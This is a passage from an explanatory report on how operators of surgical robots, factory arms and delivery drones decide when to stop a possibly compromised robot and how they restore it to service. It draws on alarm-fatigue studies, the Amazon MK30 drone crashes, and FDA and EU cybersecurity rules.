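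In another scenario, two robots shared a kiln. When the alarm came, it was too late to prevent a collision by slowing down, and an abrupt stop might have made one robot drop its workpiece. An earlier alarm would have left better options, but earlier alarms tend to be false more often. Engineers at a fertiliser plant accepted that trade-off after the researchers found a similar weakness in a computer model of the plant's boiler. The plant now intervenes earlier and checks that its valves respond properly.

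Before an incident, operators should therefore set a deadline for any extra check. If the result hasn't arrived by then, they should act on the current value of *p*.

### Case 1: an alarm while an artery is clamped

In this invented case, a surgeon is removing a kidney tumour and has clamped the artery to the kidney. A network monitor reports suspicious commands, but the instruments still follow the surgeon's hands. The surgeon needs about five more minutes to finish the stitches and release the clamp. With the detection figures used above, *p* is 0.9%.

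Let the harm from an ordinary conversion be 1. Converting with the clamp on causes a harm of 20, because the kidney goes without blood while the team changes over. If the robot is compromised, five more minutes of robotic surgery would cause an average harm of 50, and continuing to the end would cause 200.

| Choice | Expected loss after one alarm (*p* = 0.9%) | Expected loss after a second, independent sign (*p* = 47%) |
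|---|---|---|
| Convert at once | 20 | 20 |
| Finish the stitches, release the clamp, then convert | 1.5 | 25 |
| Finish the operation with the robot | 1.9 | 95 |

After one alarm, the surgeon should finish the stitches. The difference between converting afterwards and continuing with the robot is small, so the team can use the time after releasing the clamp for another check. If a second, independent sign appears while the clamp is still on, converting at once is better. The two options are equally bad when *p* is 38%.

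In the meantime, a second surgeon can scrub and the nurse can lay out instruments for open surgery. This saves most of the roughly two minutes that a surgeon at the console would need to reach the table. If it reduces the harm of an immediate conversion from 20 to 8, the break-even point falls to 14%. Preparing does very little harm if the alarm is false, so the team should start at the first alarm.

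### Case 2: a factory arm that drifts

A camera above a fenced welding arm shows the tool 1.5 millimetres from its position in the arm's own data. The cause could be wear, a knocked camera, or an attacker.

*ViSTR-GP* (2025) presents a detector of this kind that uses a camera to estimate what the robot is doing. It argues that attackers can fool some existing methods by replaying genuine data, and that these methods often raise false alarms. The detector is trained only on data from normal operation, so it should catch unfamiliar attacks, but it would presumably also flag wear.

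In this example, the arm feeds the car line described earlier, where a buffer covers the first 40 minutes of a stop and a two-hour stop costs £864,000. A technician can check the arm with a separate gauge in 20 minutes for £300. A bad weld costs £500 to repair, so repairing one on every car in a 240-car shift would cost £120,000.

The factory should check the arm immediately. The buffer keeps the line running, and £300 is worth spending if the chance of a real drift is more than 0.25%.

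Now suppose the gauge confirms the drift and the repair would take two hours. Stopping at once costs £864,000, but finishing the shift and repairing the welds costs at most £120,000. *C* is smaller than *S1*, so the rule doesn't justify an immediate stop. The factory can set aside every car body welded since the last good measurement, keep people out of the cell and repair the arm after the shift.

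If the factory can't hold the car bodies back, cars with weak welds may reach customers and *C* might be £20 million, so it should stop the arm at once. It should do the same if the arm works beside people without a fence, because an intruder who can shift a weld may also be able to injure someone.

The cause of the drift makes little difference to these cars, but it matters for the factory's other robots. Before anyone resets the arm, the technician should copy its settings and compare them with a trusted backup. An unexplained change would raise *p* for every arm on the same network.

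### Case 3: position errors in several drones

Ten delivery drones take position corrections from the same service. In 1 of every 10,000 delivery rounds, an attacker compromises the service and affects all ten. Each drone checks its position against its camera and has the same alarm as before, which detects 95% of attacks and has a 1% false alarm rate.

Landing one drone early costs 1 unit. Landing all ten at once costs 20 units instead of 10, because they need the same landing places and crews. Letting one compromised drone fly on costs 50 units, and letting all ten fly on when all are compromised costs 500. Landing therefore costs less than flying on, on average, when the probability of compromise is above 2% for one drone or 4% for the whole fleet.

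When the first drone raises an alarm, *p* rises from 0.01% to 0.9% for all ten, including those that have not yet checked their positions. This is too low to justify landing the fleet, but high enough that every drone should run the check immediately. If the next drone to check also raises an alarm, *p* rises to 47% and all ten should land. An operator who treated the two alarms as separate events would put each drone's *p* at 0.9%, below the threshold for landing even one, and leave the whole fleet in the air.

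If only half of all attacks affect the whole fleet, the first alarm raises *p* for the other nine drones to about 0.5%.

Drones that find nothing wrong also provide evidence. If the other eight drones have checked their positions without raising an alarm, an attack on the shared service is very unlikely, because each would have had a 95% chance of detecting it. The two affected drones may have passed the same local transmitter, in which case only the drones near it need to land or divert.

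A single innocent cause, such as a solar storm or a faulty map, can also set off every alarm. If this happens in 1 of every 1,000 rounds, *p* is only about 6% even after ten alarms. Landing is still the right choice, because 6% is above 4% and a drone with a wrong position can hit a building even if nobody is attacking it. But treating the alarms as independent can make an operator far too certain of an attack.

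### If nobody knows how likely an attack is

These calculations assume that attackers compromise robots at a rate of 1 in 10,000, but nobody knows the true rate, which could be ten times higher or lower. An operator can test whether a rate that different would change the decision. In this table, *S0* and *S1* are 1, and the alarm has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

| *C* | Threshold | 1 compromise in 100,000 (*p* after an alarm 0.09%) | 1 in 10,000 (0.9%) | 1 in 1,000 (8.7%) |
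|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| 50 | 2% | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| 200 | 0.5% | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The uncertainty affects the decision only in the middle rows, where the operator gains most from another check or a slower mode. The losses are also uncertain, so the operator should vary them in the same way.

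Under a worst-case rule, the operator ignores probabilities and picks the choice whose worst result is least bad. In the clamping case, the operator would convert at once after any alarm, because 20 is less than 200. But only about 1 alarm in 106 is genuine, so about 105 patients would undergo a dangerous conversion for every one whose robot was compromised. The rule makes more sense when stopping causes little loss and the possible harm is irreversible, such as a release of toxic gas.

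Operators can also set their limits in advance. A hospital might decide that after one alarm during clamping, the surgeon finishes the stitches and then converts, but after two independent signs, the surgeon converts at once. Experts can then debate the numbers before an operation, and nobody has to calculate during one. A fixed response can still be wrong in a situation nobody planned for, as when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath, so a person should always be able to stop the robot earlier than the limit requires.

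### If an attacker causes the alarms

Tests on the Raven II showed that attackers can trigger an automatic stop on purpose. Attackers can also cause false alarms to make a team ignore real ones. If an attacker doubles the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%, *p* after an alarm falls to about 0.5%, just under the threshold for *C* = 200. A team that applied the rule correctly would then continue after an alarm, and the attacker could begin the real attack. Axelsson mentions similar old security advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

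The rule needs safeguards against an attacker who adapts. When stopping would be dangerous, the robot should first require confirmation from a source the attacker is unlikely to control. Operators should calculate *S0* and *S1* for the worst moment someone could trigger the alarm, not an average one. An alarm that someone has deliberately triggered is also evidence of an intruder, even if the robot is sound. The operator may be right to finish the task, but should investigate before starting the next one.

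### If one party pays and another is hurt

The total of all losses doesn't show who suffers them. A delivery company pays for grounding its fleet, while the people under the route bear most of the danger if the fleet keeps flying. If the company counts only a quarter of the harm to them, *C* falls from 200 to 50 and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 2%. If an alarm then puts *p* at 0.9%, the company would keep flying when it should land.

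The medical version of the rule can include such differences. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm from treatment by a number that reflects how much it matters to the patient. In surgery, the patient bears most of the harm from either mistake, so the surgeon can ask before the operation how the patient weighs a larger wound against a small risk of severe injury.

Residents under a flight path have no such conversation with the drone company. Even if a regulator required the company to count harm to them in full, residents would still bear a risk they never accepted, for little benefit. This is a good argument for a fixed ceiling, such as a ban on flying over houses when *p* is above a certain level, regardless of the losses from delay. The ceiling may cause some unnecessary landings. It could also harm patients if the drones carry blood, so a regulator might set a different ceiling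 for medical flights.

### How operators respond to alarms

The rule can justify stopping a robot after an alarm that is false 99 times out of 100, but people are unlikely to follow it for long. Drawing on studies of industrial plants, Axelsson suggests that most operators have lost faith in a system by the time half of its alarms are false.

Hospitals already have a problem with too many alarms. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, less than 23% of intensive-care alarms require any action. Staff who hear too many alarms can become less sensitive to them, which is known as alarm fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications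 and found that alarm fatigue was linked to slower responses and that some staff turned alarms down or off. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* describes the problem among anaesthesia staff, who would also hear a surgical robot's alarms.

Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires. For example, *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* reports an average fatigue score of 27.6 among nurses who said that fewer than 30% of their alarms needed no action, and 35.4 among those who said more than 70% did. Tired nurses may remember more useless alarms, so the survey can't show whether the alarms caused the fatigue.

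Experiments on whether drivers heed warnings have had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warnings about road hazards whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings about equally often at different false alarm rates.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) say in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that alarm designers usually prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. They asked 80 students to pick out faulty products on a screen. Half had help from a system that was right 90% of the time, which was better than they could do alone. These students relied on the system too little, but did better when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. The other half had a system that was right only 70% of the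 time, and they followed its advice more than they should have, with or without feedback.

Half of the products in that experiment were faulty, whereas attacks on robots are rare. An operator might work for years without ever learning whether a decision to continue was correct. Drills with staged alarms could give operators some of that feedback.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which both experts and beginners monitored automation less carefully when it rarely failed. A surgeon who has never seen a robot malfunction may therefore be slow to recognise an attack. Reducing false alarms is still worthwhile, but it won't keep people alert by itself.

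The nurses and students in these studies lost no production by responding to an alarm. A supervisor who stops a car line can cost the company hundreds of thousands of pounds, and everyone will know who did it if the alarm is false. If the supervisor lets the line run, probably nothing will happen, because the alarm is probably false. Under production pressure, letting the line run therefore usually works out better for the supervisor, even when the possible harm justifies a stop.

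Clear authority to stop a robot may help. At Colonial Pipeline, the control-room supervisor could order the halt without waiting for an executive. This probably saved time, although one case can't show that the policy sped up the halt. A factory can name the people who may stop each robot and promise not to punish a stop made in good faith. It can also adjust the shift's production target after a false alarm, so that a supervisor who followed the rule doesn't miss the target as a result.

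## Changing a robot's behaviour and returning it to service

After a stop, the operator usually has to change something before using the robot again, or the same attack or fault could recur. The change may be as small as unplugging a network cable or as large as replacing an AI model. It can also introduce a new fault. In December 2024, for example, a software update led two Amazon delivery drones to switch off their motors more than 180 feet above the ground.

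### Five ways to change a robot

The times in this table are rough estimates for one site that already has the staff and files it needs.

| Change | Time needed | What to test again | New fault it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the network | Minutes to hours | Remote stop, alarms, delivery of jobs and data | The operator loses a stop or an alarm that used the same connection |
| Lower the speed or force | Minutes to a day | The task with a real load, and the stopping distance | A dropped part, or a drone that runs out of battery |
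| Disable a function | Hours to days | Everything that relies on it | Another function fails because it needed the disabled one |
| Patch the software | Days to months | Calibration, and every safety function the new code could affect | A fault in something that used to work |
| Retrain or replace an AI model | Weeks to months | All tasks, including those the old model did well | The robot loses an ability or behaves differently in rare situations |

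The first three changes are useful as temporary protection because staff can make them quickly and undo them later, but they leave the flaw in the robot. For example, turning off the Dashboard Server on a Universal Robots arm blocks attacks through the 2026 flaw, but other computers can then no longer use the server to start the arm's program.

Even lowering a limit can cause an accident. A gripper with two fingers holds a part by friction, and each finger has to press with at least this force:

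Force = mass × (9.81 + upward acceleration) ÷ (2 × friction coefficient)

With a friction coefficient of 0.3, a gripper needs 33 newtons of force to hold a 2-kilogram part when the arm is still and 43 newtons when the arm accelerates upwards at 3 metres per second squared. If a technician lowers the gripper's force limit from 60 newtons to 35, the arm can hold the part still in a test and then drop it in production. Slower movement can also spoil the work. A welding arm at half speed puts twice as much heat into each millimetre of the seam unless somebody also reduces the welding power.

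AI models are the hardest to retest. With ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions use the changed code, but retraining can alter a model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the change. To show with 95% confidence that a new model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble the real work. The team can keep the old model in case the new one fails, but if it replaced the old model because printed text could manipulate it, reinstalling that model restores the weakness.

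### Why two drones switched off their motors

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software for its MK30 drone at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. Shortly before 10 a.m., one drone dropped a package at a dummy house and returned to its landing pad. At 217 feet (66 metres) it cut power to all six propellers and fell. A second drone did the same at 183 feet four minutes later, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation.

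The MK30 measured its height with lidar, which bounces laser pulses off the ground. False readings caused the software on both drones to register a landing and shut down the motors, as it would after any landing. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's accident record, gives the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

Accounts differ on what confused the lidar. Claims Journal, citing NTSB documents, reports that the update had made the sensor more vulnerable to rain, and it describes light rain that morning. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area. Both could be right if a light shower missed the nearest weather station. For a later crash at the same range, the NTSB's report used readings from a station about a mile away, taken 20 minutes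 after the accident.

The drone's predecessor, the MK27, had a safeguard against this kind of error: squat switches, two metal prongs under the drone that pushed in when it touched the ground. Three unnamed people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the MK30 lacked these switches, and one said the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. The NTSB cited only the software in its probable cause. Amazon called the reporting "misleading" and said it had found ways to replicate the switches.

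If the sources describe the MK27 correctly, its switches would probably have prevented both crashes. At 217 feet neither switch would have been pressed in, so no second sensor would have confirmed the lidar's false reading, whatever its cause. A second lidar would have been a weaker safeguard, because the same conditions might have caused both to give false readings. Amazon is right that a different system brings its own faults, since a switch can jam.

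Amazon may have removed the switches because it had changed how it delivers packages. Engineers designed the MK27 so it could land in customers' yards, while the MK30 drops packages from the air. But the MK30 still lands at its base after every flight. Before removing a safeguard, designers should therefore check every situation where the robot relies on it, including those the redesign doesn't change.

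### How long approval and return took

| Date | Event | Days after the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2024 | Two test drones cut their motors in the air | 0 |
| 17 January 2025 | Amazon stops customer deliveries | 32 |
| 21 February | Another MK30 crashes in a test | 67 |
| 12 March | The FAA approves the test plan for the updated software | 86 |
| 31 March | Amazon announces that deliveries have resumed | 105 |

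Amazon's pause in drone deliveries began on 17 January, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon resumes drone deliveries*, and lasted about ten weeks. Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents* reports that the pause was voluntary but that Amazon needed FAA approval to resume. The approval came 54 days into the pause.

Amazon said the crashes weren't the "primary reason" for stopping and attributed the pause to dust in the Phoenix area, which could in extremely rare cases give a drone a false reading of its height. The crashes involved the same kind of error, even if the cause was different. Continuing deliveries for a month after the crashes may have been reasonable if the delivery fleet wasn't using the new software, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether it was.

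It is also hard to judge how thoroughly Amazon tested the correction. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that Amazon evaluated the changes in more than 5,000 test flights, totalling 908 hours. Amazon's own page gives 5,166 flights and 1,300 hours "to date" for its testing of the MK30 over a longer period. Amazon could therefore have made far fewer than 5,000 flights with the corrected software.

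The conditions of the flights also matter more than the total number. If only 1% of 5,000 flights took place in rain, and all 50 of those went well, up to about 6% of flights in rain could still fail.

In the February crash, Amazon was testing how the MK30 lands when something goes wrong. Staff had put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone overhead, so the MK30 descended. It hit the cart and came to rest on the ground, then climbed again unintentionally, began to swing and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) attributes the accident to the drone's failure to stay clear of the cart, and doesn't link it to the altitude software. Still, the crash is a reason to test whether a landing detector can wrongly stop the motors in the air or leave them running on the ground.

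Amazon later said it now uses several sensor inputs so that a single false lidar reading can't cause an accident. It declined to explain how the system works, so outsiders can't check whether those inputs could fail together.

### Why patches arrive late

Amazon controls the drone, its software and the fleet. Most hospitals and factories depend on a supplier for at least one of these, which adds delays. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*, which covers the Universal Robots flaw, notes that a patch "does nothing until someone actually installs it".

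A supplier has to validate a patch by testing whether the robot still works safely with it installed. The site then has to repeat the testing with its own tools and programs. NIST's guide to industrial security recommends both rounds of testing and notes that operators have to plan outages days or weeks ahead.

Waiting for a planned maintenance stop can save a lot of money. On the car line described earlier, a two-hour stop during production costs £864,000, while the same work during a planned stop may cost only the technicians' labour. Suppose the supplier needs four weeks to test a patch, the factory needs another two, and the line has a planned stop every 12 weeks. The wait for the next stop averages six weeks, so the patch takes 12 weeks on average and up to 18 to install. Quicker measures, such as restricting the robot's network access, have to protect it in the meantime.

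Some owners can't install a patch themselves. The supplier may allow only its own technicians to change the software, particularly on a surgical robot. One technician may serve many hospitals, which will all want a visit in the same week if the robot has a serious flaw.

Other robots will never get a patch, because the supplier has gone out of business or no longer supports the model. Only about half of the robot-specific flaws in the database described earlier had a confirmed fix. The owner of an unsupported robot can isolate it, limit it to tasks in which an attacker could do little harm, or replace it. A buyer can ask for a guaranteed support period in the contract.

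### What the FDA and the EU require

The FDA updated its cybersecurity guidance for medical devices in February 2026. According to Bagaria and colleagues, it covers secure design, handling flaws after sale, and a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in a device. FDA guidance is only advice, although they write that it "enforces" these principles. The binding duties come from section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applies to device applications submitted since 29 March 2023.

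Under that law, manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet must give the FDA the component list and a plan for handling flaws. They must release patches for known unacceptable flaws on a regular schedule, and patches for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. These duties may not apply to an older surgical robot until its manufacturer submits a new application for it.

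FDA approval may delay patches less than hospitals expect, because the agency generally doesn't review a change in advance if its only purpose is to strengthen security. The manufacturer still has to validate the change.

For AI devices, a manufacturer can also include a predetermined change control plan in its FDA application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the plan for an AI model that marks blood vessels in the surgeon's picture could allow retraining on more images, provided the new model performs at least as well on a fixed set of test images. Letting the model move an instrument would need a new application. The plan saves time only for changes the manufacturer foresaw, so it may not help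 after an unexpected attack.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers factory robots and most other products with software. It excludes medical devices and products certified under EU aviation law, so it doesn't apply to surgical robots or to delivery drones with that certification.

The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must:

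- warn the authorities within 24 hours;
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

For a severe security incident, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. Those two deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, which makes them more workable than the 96-hour limit in the proposed US drone rule.

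The duty to provide security updates applies to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027. The support period must reflect how long customers can expect to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the product has a shorter life. These duties fall mainly on manufacturers, so a factory can still leave an available update uninstalled.

### Returning the robot to service

Once the robot is in a safe state, staff should preserve the evidence before repairing anything. They start with working memory because cutting the power can erase it, as happened after Triton's first shutdown. Logs may be overwritten within days, while stored files and physical damage last longer. At a crashed drone, though, the crew may have to disconnect a hot battery before copying anything.

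The operator can't assume that official investigators will collect this evidence. The NTSB classed the Waco cable strike as a "non-action event" and did not investigate it, according to FLYING. It did investigate the February test crash, but did not travel to the scene.

The team then looks for a cause that explains both the failure and why the safeguards didn't prevent it. In the MK30 crashes, the software accepted a false height reading, and apparently no independent sensor could override it. Keeping the drones out of the rain would have corrected neither problem. If the team finds no cause, it can fit a replacement controller, keep the old one for examination and return the robot to service with tighter limits.

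Next, staff restore the software and settings from copies they trust. The newest backup may be a poor choice because it may date from after the break-in. In the Triton case, the intruders had been in the plant's networks for almost a year. A checksum, a short value calculated from a file, can reveal whether somebody has altered a copy, as long as the original value is stored where the intruders couldn't change it. An old copy also contains old flaws and perhaps old passwords, so staff should install patches and change credentials before reconnecting the robot.

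Software that matches the trusted copy can still be wrong for the robot, because a technician may have replaced a motor or moved a sensor after the copy was made. Staff therefore need to measure the robot's position against an external reference and compare every speed, force and zone limit with the approved list. They should also trigger each protective stop and measure how far the robot travels before it halts.

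The first tests take place with nobody in reach. After that, the robot returns in stages, and the team writes down beforehand what would make it stop again:

| Stage | Surgical robot | Factory arm | Drone fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people in reach | Moves its instruments in a practice model | Runs empty in a closed cell, then with scrap parts | Flies over an empty range, in the weather that caused the fault |
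| Limited work | Simple operations, with a team ready to convert | Runs slowly while staff measure every part | A few drones fly from one base over open ground |
| Normal work with extra checks | All operations, with a review of the logs after each | Full speed, with more frequent measurements | More bases join, one at a time |
| Stop again if | An instrument moves without a command | A part is out of tolerance or a setting has changed | Two height or position sources disagree |

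A stage has to last long enough to reveal a fault. If a fault affects 1 flight in 200, a stage of 300 flights has a 78% chance of revealing it, and a stage of 600 has a 95% chance. A team that can't run that many flights should stay longer at the limited stage.

### Restarting quickly or keeping the evidence

A quick restart saves money, but it can destroy evidence or lead to a repeat of the accident. Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit a crane in Arizona on Wednesday 1 October 2025. On Thursday, federal investigators said they would look into the collisions. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reports that Amazon announced the same day that deliveries would resume on Friday. Shepardson's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (2025) reports that Amazon said it had completed its own review.

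One day may have been enough to route drones around that crane, but finding out why two drones failed to avoid it is likely to take longer, and the cause could matter at every other crane on a route. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two collisions with one obstacle within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem". Amazon had previously tested the MK30 against a crane, so the review also needed to cover what those tests had missed. The public evidence doesn't show whether the quick restart was safe.

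Operators can reduce the conflict by preparing for it. On the car line described earlier, the buffer lasts 40 minutes, so taking 30 minutes to copy a controller's memory and logs loses no output if the arm can restart straight afterwards. Once the buffer runs out, each hour of stoppage costs £648,000. A spare controller with trusted software already installed lets the line restart while the suspect one stays untouched, and it probably costs much less than an hour of lost production. The spare helps only if the intruder can't reach it too, so staff have to block the intruder's way in before they connect it.

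A hospital with only one surgical robot can't easily swap it for another. While specialists copy the evidence, surgeons can operate without the robot or the hospital can send patients elsewhere. The hospital should arrange in advance who will do the copying. The supplier has the tools but also has an interest in the result, so an independent specialist should keep a second copy.

### Rehearsing the whole procedure

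Undocking drills prepare a surgical team for the first few minutes of an incident, but most recovery work comes later. For surgical robots, Bagaria and colleagues recommend plans for interrupted supplies and regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an incident. These discussions can reveal that nobody knows who may authorise a restart, but they can't detect an unreadable backup.

Staff also need to practise on a spare or idle robot. In the drill, they disconnect it, copy the evidence, restore it from backup and run the first stage of tests. The trainer can plant a fault beforehand, such as a slightly raised speed limit, without telling the team. Amazon tests its drones in a similar way, by shutting down a motor or the main flight computer in flight. At least one drill should exclude the site's usual robot specialist, who might be on holiday during a real attack.

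The targets here are examples, and each site should set its own:

| What to measure | Example of a target | What a poor result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to disconnect the robot while keeping its local stop | 5 minutes | Staff don't know all its connections |
| Drills in which staff copied memory before cutting the power | All those in which waiting was safe | The repair crew has no evidence procedure |
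| Backups that load and run | All | Nobody tests them after making them |
| Planted changes the team found | 9 in 10, and every change to a safety limit | The approved list is out of date |
| Time to restore one robot | 3 hours, in two drills in a row | The work depends on one specialist |
| Drills in which the team halted a restart when a stop condition occurred | All | Production pressure overrides the plan |

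Restoring all the robots at a site can take much longer than the time for one robot suggests. If each arm takes three hours, two technicians working separately need 60 hours of continuous work to restore a plant's 40 arms. A site with many robots should therefore decide in advance which ones to restore first.

Recovery time is also the drill result that teams can most easily improve by skipping checks. A team fails the drill if it restores an arm in two hours but misses the planted speed limit. Refusing to restart after finding an unexplained setting counts as a pass.
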